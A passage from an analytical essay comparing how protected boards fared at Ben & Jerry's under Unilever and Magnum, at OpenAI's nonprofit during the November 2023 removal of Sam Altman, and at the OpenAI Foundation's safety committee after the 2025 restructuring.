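Unilever also tolerated campaigns that it is unlikely to have run under its own name. In 2018 Ben & Jerry's launched a flavour called Pecan Resist to oppose the Trump administration's policies. Such campaigns suited the brand and may have helped sell it, so they are weaker evidence of influence than a dispute in which Unilever gave up money. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, nevertheless described the board's role as permanent, saying "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

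### The West Bank dispute

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, citing human rights. The directors say that Unilever supported them at first. Fortune (2022) reported that Avi Zinger, whose company had sold the ice cream in Israel for 34 years, sued over the loss of his licence, and that investors sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the board's decision. Several American states, acting under laws against boycotts of Israel, also sold their pension funds' Unilever shares or stopped buying more.

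In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, who could continue to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever said it had the right to make the sale. It was responsible for finance and operations, and selling a regional business could reasonably count as both. The board replied that it had authority over the use of the trademark. But the brand clause allows directors to block actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and Unilever had made this sale itself.

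The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. A judge declined to halt the sale in August, and the sides settled in December, leaving the sale in place. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. An amendment added $2 million a year for Canaan Fair Trade, which buys almonds from Palestinian farmers, for at least ten years.

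The promise to respect the board mostly restated the 2000 contract. The payments were new, and a court could check their amounts and recipients. The independent directors also signed the settlement as parties, which they had not done in 2000, so they had a stronger claim to enforce it themselves.

### Blocked statements and a dismissed chief executive

The war in Gaza reopened the dispute within a year. According to the plaintiffs, the board and Ben & Jerry's managers proposed a statement in December 2023 calling for a permanent and immediate ceasefire, and Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally if it was published. Unilever then blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months. In February 2024, Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, told Bloomberg Television that Unilever took no position on the war, but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent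 board whose members sometimes gave their views, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The directors sued in November 2024. Two months later Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, blocked a post planned for Inauguration Day about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change. The directors say he objected because it mentioned Donald Trump.

Unilever called the statements partisan and argued that the board's responsibility for the social mission was limited and did not exclude the parent company. Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation give both sides some support. They commit the company to a "progressive, nonpartisan" mission, which supports an objection to criticism of a named president, and to nonviolent ways of achieving peace, which fits a call for a ceasefire well.

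The dispute also showed that the board's power to veto a marketing campaign did not necessarily allow it to publish one. The board needed staff to write and release posts, and the staff answered to the chief executive, whom Unilever appointed. It could therefore protect recipes with little help, but it could campaign only while the chief executive was willing to work with it.

Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, had started there as a tour guide more than thirty years earlier. The plaintiffs quote ter Kulve telling him in February 2024 to fix the board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Stever was criticised in his performance review for giving in to the directors. On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace him and gave the directors four days to respond.

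Unilever says it tried to consult the directors, they refused to engage, and Stever eventually resigned. The plaintiffs say Unilever had been considering replacing him for months, announced the decision before the consultation committee existed, and withheld the papers the directors needed. Even if they are right, the contract entitled the board only to a discussion, so Unilever could have consulted the board fully and still replaced him. Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025, saying it had lost the independence Unilever had promised.

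### How the board lost its members

By then Unilever was preparing to list its ice-cream business separately as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, which had annual sales of about €60 billion, but it would be one of Magnum's main brands, so any trouble with it would matter more to Magnum's shareholders. The plaintiffs say that a Unilever executive warned Stever that the board's behaviour would make the listing harder. The pressure on the directors therefore began under Unilever. Magnum told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance.

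The members left in stages, most of them within weeks of the spin-off:

1. During 2025, Unilever ordered the first audit of the Foundation in 24 years and withheld most of a payment due that May. It then opened an investigation into Mittal, who was both chair of the board and a trustee of the Foundation.
2. On 6 December 2025 Magnum separated from Unilever, which kept a stake of just under 20 per cent.
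3. Between 12 and 15 December, Magnum introduced new governance documents. They limited directors to nine years and counted the years already served. They also required directors to sign a new code of conduct, and changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet with no independent director present.
4. Mittal, who had joined in 2008, lost her seat at once. Magnum told two other long-serving directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, that they had to go by the end of the year.
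5. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, formerly the company's head of social mission. Ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, called this "excellent news", but days later Magnum rejected Miller under bylaws that, the plaintiffs say, it had adopted after his appointment and backdated.
6. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the two who remained both had links to Magnum or Unilever.

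The contract forbade Conopco to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked, and no majority had. Magnum replied that it hadn't removed anyone, but had changed the qualifications for the job, which some directors no longer met. A company could use such changes to force out directors it had promised not to remove.

The term limit explains only three of the six departures. The plaintiffs say the new code was aimed at the other three directors, and that it would have given Magnum access to directors' phones and a say over what they posted on social media. They had signed Unilever's code from 2000 as part of the 2022 settlement, but did not sign this one.

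The 2000 contract contains a narrow eligibility rule. It defines an "Ineligible Director" as someone who was already on the board in April 2000 and refused to sell their shares, publicly disparaged the deal or tried to stop it. The rule sets no maximum term and does not apply to anyone who joined later. The contract also requires the company to amend its bylaws as needed to carry out the arrangement. It does not expressly prohibit later bylaws that would undermine it, nor does it require the independent directors to consent to such bylaws.

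The Foundation lost its funding in the same weeks. Magnum made further funding depend on term limits for trustees and restrictions on their criticism of Magnum. The contract already allowed the board to fund the Foundation only if its trustees did not disparage Ben & Jerry's, its products or its management, but that clause did not mention the parent company. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the court granted the Foundation's request to join the directors' lawsuit.

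### The companies' case

Unilever and Magnum say they lawfully applied governance rules in December 2025, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). They argue that they amended the bylaws properly, that the new text partly codified existing requirements, and that the directors gave up the right to object when they accepted earlier bylaw changes in 2022. They also cite European standards on how long directors should serve. Britain's corporate governance code, for instance, says that serving more than nine years may compromise a director's independence. But such codes are mainly for listed companies. Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont subsidiary, and Unilever had not applied such a limit to its board in 25 years.

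Their reasons for acting against Mittal went beyond her length of service. Magnum told investors in late 2025 that the audit had found serious weaknesses in the Foundation's financial controls and governance, including conflicts of interest, and that she no longer met the criteria to serve. In September 2026 it also accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct and of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

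The plaintiffs say that the audit found no wrongdoing, and that Unilever has never shown them the auditor's instructions or report. They also allege that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent post at a well-funded charity if she resigned and the directors dropped their case, and threatened to publicise the allegations if she refused. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. Outsiders cannot judge the audit without reading it. It came after 24 years without one and during a lawsuit, which suggests that it had more than one purpose, but it could still have found real problems.

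The companies have a stronger contractual case on the Foundation's funding. The contract guaranteed donations for ten years. After that, they were to continue unless the Foundation's "activities and performance" ceased to be reasonably acceptable to Unilever. The companies read this as discretion to stop. The Foundation points to the word "reasonably" and says a court must decide whether the companies' objections met that standard. Under either reading, the Foundation's position was weaker after the guarantee ended in 2010.

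The commercial complaint is also serious. The board chose its own members, had no duty to balance the budget, and could take positions whose costs fell on Unilever's other businesses. The West Bank decision led to two lawsuits and prompted public investors to sell shares, though the total cost is hard to estimate. Unilever also lost sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries, but consumers there were angry that Western governments were not doing more to stop Israel's offensive, and a ban on statements about Gaza would not have pleased them.

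Fortune (2026) quotes Whitney Nguyen of the investment firm NorthStar, who had the opposite worry. She said that the brand's value comes from its social mission, and that the company had dismantled that mission. If she is right, the board supplied something Unilever needed. But its directors could not take the name or trademarks with them when they left, and any loss of goodwill would take years to appear in the accounts.

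### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten counts in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Castel acknowledged a tension between the clauses that gave the board authority and those that limited the directors' power to sue. But he wrote that the contract listed the board's powers exhaustively, and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

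The directors had argued that this reading made their powers worthless. The contract called them custodians of the brand, with primary responsibility for safeguarding it, but if they could not go to court, only Unilever or a chief executive it had chosen could sue Unilever. They were right about the practical result. But the contract named the people who could enforce particular promises, including two individuals for the promise on the living wage, so it was hard to argue that the drafters had simply assumed the directors could enforce the rest.

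The counts that fell covered the company's political activism, including the blocked statements. Ben & Jerry's itself is no longer a plaintiff, and Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Castel did not decide whether Unilever had kept its promises on the social mission, only that these plaintiffs could not bring the claims. Three disputes continue:

- whether Unilever failed to pay the last $2.5 million that it owed to human-rights and humanitarian groups under the 2022 settlement;
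- whether it failed to make the yearly payments to Canaan Fair Trade;
- whether Magnum could impose the new eligibility rules on the board.

The funding of the Foundation and the replacement of Stever are not among them.

The eligibility claim is the most important one left. The contract expressly lets former directors sue over their removal, and lets a court order a party to keep its promises rather than just pay damages. If the directors win, they might regain their seats. They could then choose successors and veto marketing again, but under this ruling they could not make Ben & Jerry's sue its parent for blocking a statement or cutting off the Foundation. If they lose, a parent in Magnum's position could dismiss almost any protected board by changing its membership qualifications.

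Just Food reported that Magnum welcomed the decision. Cohen has turned to a boycott, telling Fortune that a small group fighting a large company with unlimited money for lawyers should appeal to public opinion instead. He wants Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who support its original mission, and has threatened to extend the boycott to all Magnum's brands if it refuses. Magnum's sales rose 12.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to €2.51 billion, according to RetailDetail's *L'été prolongé fait sonner la caisse chez Magnum*. That figure covers the whole group during a long, hot European summer, so sales of Ben & Jerry's could still have fallen.

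## OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board kept legal control of the business that later grew under it and launched ChatGPT. The board could dismiss the chief executive, a power that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked, although they could block a recipe. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

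### A $30 million grant and a board seat

By November 2023, people worried about AI risk had sat on OpenAI's board for years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. As part of the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

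Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that they expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. They considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading laboratories openly trying to build transformative AI. If such AI arrived within twenty years, they thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week to argue for research on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

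The same document disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to rank the laboratories, so OpenAI employees may have helped choose OpenAI for the grant.

Karnofsky's seat gave him real influence because the board was small. After Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed four directors: Karnofsky, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. But the grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. Its staff were comfortable with such a large grant partly because OpenAI had other funders, which also meant that OpenAI could manage without Open Philanthropy's money. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the size of the grant.

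Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Karnofsky later discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which is quoted in the forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. He said that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time, and that taking part in early decisions had brought benefits. He did not name a decision that the seat had changed, possibly because directors have to keep board discussions confidential. Without an example, outsiders cannot tell how much influence he had.

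Critics thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did harm. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a leading AI safety funder. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Contributors to the forum thread worried that such an endorsement drew people into a company that was speeding up AI. One guessed that staff who shared Open Philanthropy's outlook had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant.

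Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in OpenAI's decisions. This is a fair answer to the complaint about money, since OpenAI could have raised $30 million elsewhere. It is a weaker answer to Hoffman, because the endorsement was public but the benefits of the board seat have not been disclosed.

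Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

### Legal control and practical dependence

Donations could not pay for the computers that large AI models need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a *capped-profit* company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

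OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the company. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote on who served. Most directors could not own a stake in the company. The board would also decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology did not cover. The board therefore had control as well as influence. It had no parent company that could rewrite its bylaws, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

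Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in November 2018, believed at first that this structure could resist pressure from investors. But she testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. If there were none, the directors had no full-time staff of their own to check what Altman told them.

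Microsoft supplied much of the money and computing, starting with $1 billion in 2019, but had no seat on the board. It also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so choosing OpenAI was a "one-way door". He therefore made sure that Microsoft had access to the partnership's technology and kept developing its own expertise. By 2023 Microsoft had licences, machines and cash to fall back on if the partnership broke down, while OpenAI had no second supplier on that scale.

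The cap on profits was also looser than its name suggests. In January 2023, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, its president told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A footnote described an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would roughly double the $92 billion within four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the deal without properly assessing what it got in return. When Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer said only that it could have had more.

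### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

The public knew little about how the board had reached its decision until most of the participants testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted Altman removed.

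On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The jurors never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors also did not have to decide whether the board was right to remove Altman.

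The testimony is still the best evidence about Altman's removal. Toner attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, citing concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported her evidence alongside his denial that he was dishonest. McCauley said that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Any company's board might have these concerns, and much of the testimony corrects the popular account that directors afraid of AI dismissed Altman for moving too fast. But the directors relied on him for information about safety, so their concerns about trust and safety were hard to separate.

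Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the most detailed account of the preparations. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which covers part of his questioning in October 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That changed in 2023, when several departures left a board of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independents: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the independents made up a majority of four out of six.

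At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

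One allegation directly concerning safety was that Altman had lied to Murati. Sutskever wrote that the lie was about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about putting GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not thought to question the people he named, and he knew of no other director who had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Schizer testified that if the allegation was true, no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

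These gaps weaken the memo, but Murati did not disown her complaints. She testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed that it was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it went against his financial interest. That reason does not apply to his criticism of the board's methods, although that criticism reflected badly on him too.

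### 17 to 22 November 2023

The directors voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told him on Friday, then announced, without giving an example, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Murati became interim chief executive. Nadella testified that he had no advance notice and never got a clear explanation, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. McCauley said she and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

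After Altman's removal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The remark angered staff, but it had a basis in OpenAI's structure, because directors who owe their duty to a charitable purpose may have to let a subsidiary fail if they believe it has become dangerous. Sutskever thought Toner could be right in extreme circumstances, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

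That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, probably on Saturday 18 November. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter, but did not know which side had proposed it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. This is one man's memory of a short conversation. If it is accurate, the directors were still looking for someone to run the company after dismissing its chief executive.

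Within 24 hours of Sam Altman's removal, Microsoft had a plan to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff at a cost of nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar's report of Satya Nadella's testimony.

On Sunday the board negotiated with Altman but would not accept his terms. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Evidence from the trial showed that Murati had talked to Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the board's original decision. During the crisis Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Late that night Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

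On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The number of signatures rose from about 500 that morning to over 700 by the evening, and the page on Murati's deposition gives the total as over 750, out of a staff of about 770. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the removal. Nadella said the same day that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

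Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. Before his removal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Press reports said the sale was in doubt after he was removed, and it went ahead after he returned. This does not show that money was why employees signed the letter calling for his return, and many admired him or were angry that nobody would tell them why he had been removed. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his own stake that weekend, and Sutskever said no.

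The two sides announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, and its outline was public by Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director, and accepted an internal investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Meyer (2023) titled an article on the result *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

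Text messages from those days show that Microsoft took part in the search for more directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave Greene a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The charter did allow the board to ignore him, but the previous directors had just lost their seats after making a decision without asking him.

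Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. In March 2024 WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the investigation, concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman then rejoined the board. A 2025 restructuring replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls through its power to appoint and remove the directors.

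### Why the board lost

Sutskever said the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. He had seriously misjudged the employees he worked with every day, not expecting them "to feel strongly either way". The directors had no permanent successor ready. Their interim choice was a main source of their evidence, but she was also a friend of the man she replaced, and within three days she had signed a letter against them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella told the court that he had guessed the cause was jealousies or poor communication, and called the whole affair "amateur city".

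Some of the secrecy made sense. If Altman had learned of the plan, he would have needed to win over only one of the four directors in the majority, and Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board over an article in which she criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. But secrecy had served its purpose by Friday afternoon, and after that it mainly helped Altman, who could give employees his version by telephone while the directors offered none. Naming examples might have exposed Murati or invited a lawsuit, but the directors could have described their complaint in more than one vague sentence.

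A fuller explanation might have won over some employees and would have given Nadella reasons to consider, but it would not have changed what Microsoft could do. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors and made the threat of mass resignation much more credible, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

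Before Microsoft's offer, refusing to reinstate Altman might have left OpenAI badly weakened, which the directors could accept if they thought his leadership was dangerous. The offer meant that refusing might instead move the same people and much of the same work to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. This gave even a director who cared only about the mission a reason to give in.

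The offer also changed what leaving would cost each employee. For example, an engineer who expected to sell $3 million of shares might lose most of that money if she resigned alone, so her threat to leave would be weak. If Microsoft hired her and her colleagues and made up her loss, leaving would cost her little, while staying at an empty company could leave her with worthless shares. Microsoft's plan was large enough to cover such losses, since $25 billion divided equally among 770 people is more than $32 million each.

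DeepMind's founders would have had to start almost from nothing outside Google, whereas OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft, which already had all the computers and a licence to their work. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* estimated during the crisis that the move might set them back by only four to six months.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, and some employees later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that they had little wish to work for Microsoft. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure because it would have been bad for Microsoft too. The directors might have refused to give in and kept a large part of the company. But they would have risked losing all of it by relying on their own judgment of a staff whose reaction had already surprised them.

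Altman's supporters offer a simpler explanation: the board was wrong about him. The second-hand evidence and WilmerHale's conclusion both support this view. But Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he had signed the letter to save the company from destruction, so his signature doesn't show that he had decided Altman was honest.

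Whether the firing was justified does little to explain the board's defeat. Most of the people who signed the letter had never seen the memo, and Nadella made his offer without knowing why the board had fired Altman. They would probably have reacted in much the same way to a sound decision that the directors explained as poorly. The board's reasons mattered mainly because a long pattern of small deceptions is harder to explain in public than one serious act.

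The directors prepared poorly and had no allies when they removed Altman, and the removal failed because they depended on the staff and Microsoft. It might have lasted if they had chosen a successor the employees trusted and told Nadella early. But Nadella could have objected, and the directors would then have faced the same choice a few days sooner. They had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but in practice they could use it only if Microsoft declined to hire the people who disagreed with the decision.

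## The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee since October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in an October 2025 restructuring, still legally controls the company. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model. Neither DeepMind's founders nor the directors of Ben & Jerry's had such powers. But the nonprofit's board also had full legal control in November 2023, and its decision to fire Sam Altman was still reversed. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board, so it is doubtful whether the Foundation can control the company in practice.

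### How campaigners and attorneys general won the conditions

OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit a much weaker role, as a minority shareholder that made grants for health care, education and science. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission while competing with companies focused on private gain. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, OpenAI also wrote in the letter that many potential investors had stayed away because a nonprofit governed the company.

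Opponents of the plan wrote to the state attorneys general, who can enforce a charity's purpose. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, asked for a review of OpenAI's nonprofit status. Other charities wanted OpenAI's assets to go to independent nonprofits, and they cited a precedent from the 1990s. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes how California's attorneys general made sure that the public kept the benefit when nonprofit health-care providers became businesses. HealthNet's charitable assets, for example, went to a new foundation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring.

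California and Delaware both had jurisdiction, California because it supervises charities that hold assets there and Delaware because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". She opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, after prompting from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Negotiations over the details continued until late October, when both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for about twenty conditions.

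The attorneys general of California and Delaware succeeded because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. An objection could have tied up the deal in court, and investors had set deadlines for tens of billions of dollars. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment as the deal went through. OpenAI's executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, but that would not have ended Delaware's jurisdiction. The campaigners had no comparable leverage. They supplied arguments to the attorneys general, but their share of the credit is hard to judge because Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, says she began her review in response to news of the plan.

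The California Attorney General's Office (2025), in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Obsolete argued that OpenAI and its investors had largely got what they wanted, and that the law should have required OpenAI to prove that the change would advance its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but significantly worse than the structure it replaced. The table summarises its comparison.

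| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
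| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The December 2024 plan is the fairer baseline for judging what the attorneys general and campaigners achieved, because OpenAI would probably have carried it out if nobody had opposed it. Compared with that plan, they had considerable influence over who governs OpenAI but much less over the money, since every version of the plan removed the caps on investors' profits.

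### What the Foundation can do

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) sets out most of the Foundation's powers. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company's main assets, create other shares with a vote for directors, or alter the charter or bylaws in ways that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such right to refuse new bylaws.

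The company's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most questions, but the charter requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security. If releasing a model early would earn $1 billion but leave a flaw that helps criminals break into computers, the directors may not count the $1 billion as a gain to shareholders. They could still argue that the release serves the mission. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future will be safer if power is "broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believes this could approve almost any release without breaking the rule.

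The SSC oversees the company's safety and security practices for developing and releasing models. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so management cannot avoid the committee's control by setting lenient thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the papers regularly sent to its directors.

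The company must also give the Foundation the staff, technology and access to research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end this support agreement without the Foundation's consent.

Several terms let the attorneys general monitor these arrangements. The Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights. They can use that time to go to court, but they have no veto. Under the California memorandum, members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year and senior company staff four times a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum, and neither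 side can end it alone. Bonta signed the memorandum as a party, so he can sue over it, unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, who could not sue over the social mission. But he is an elected politician and can choose not to act.

### Two delayed releases

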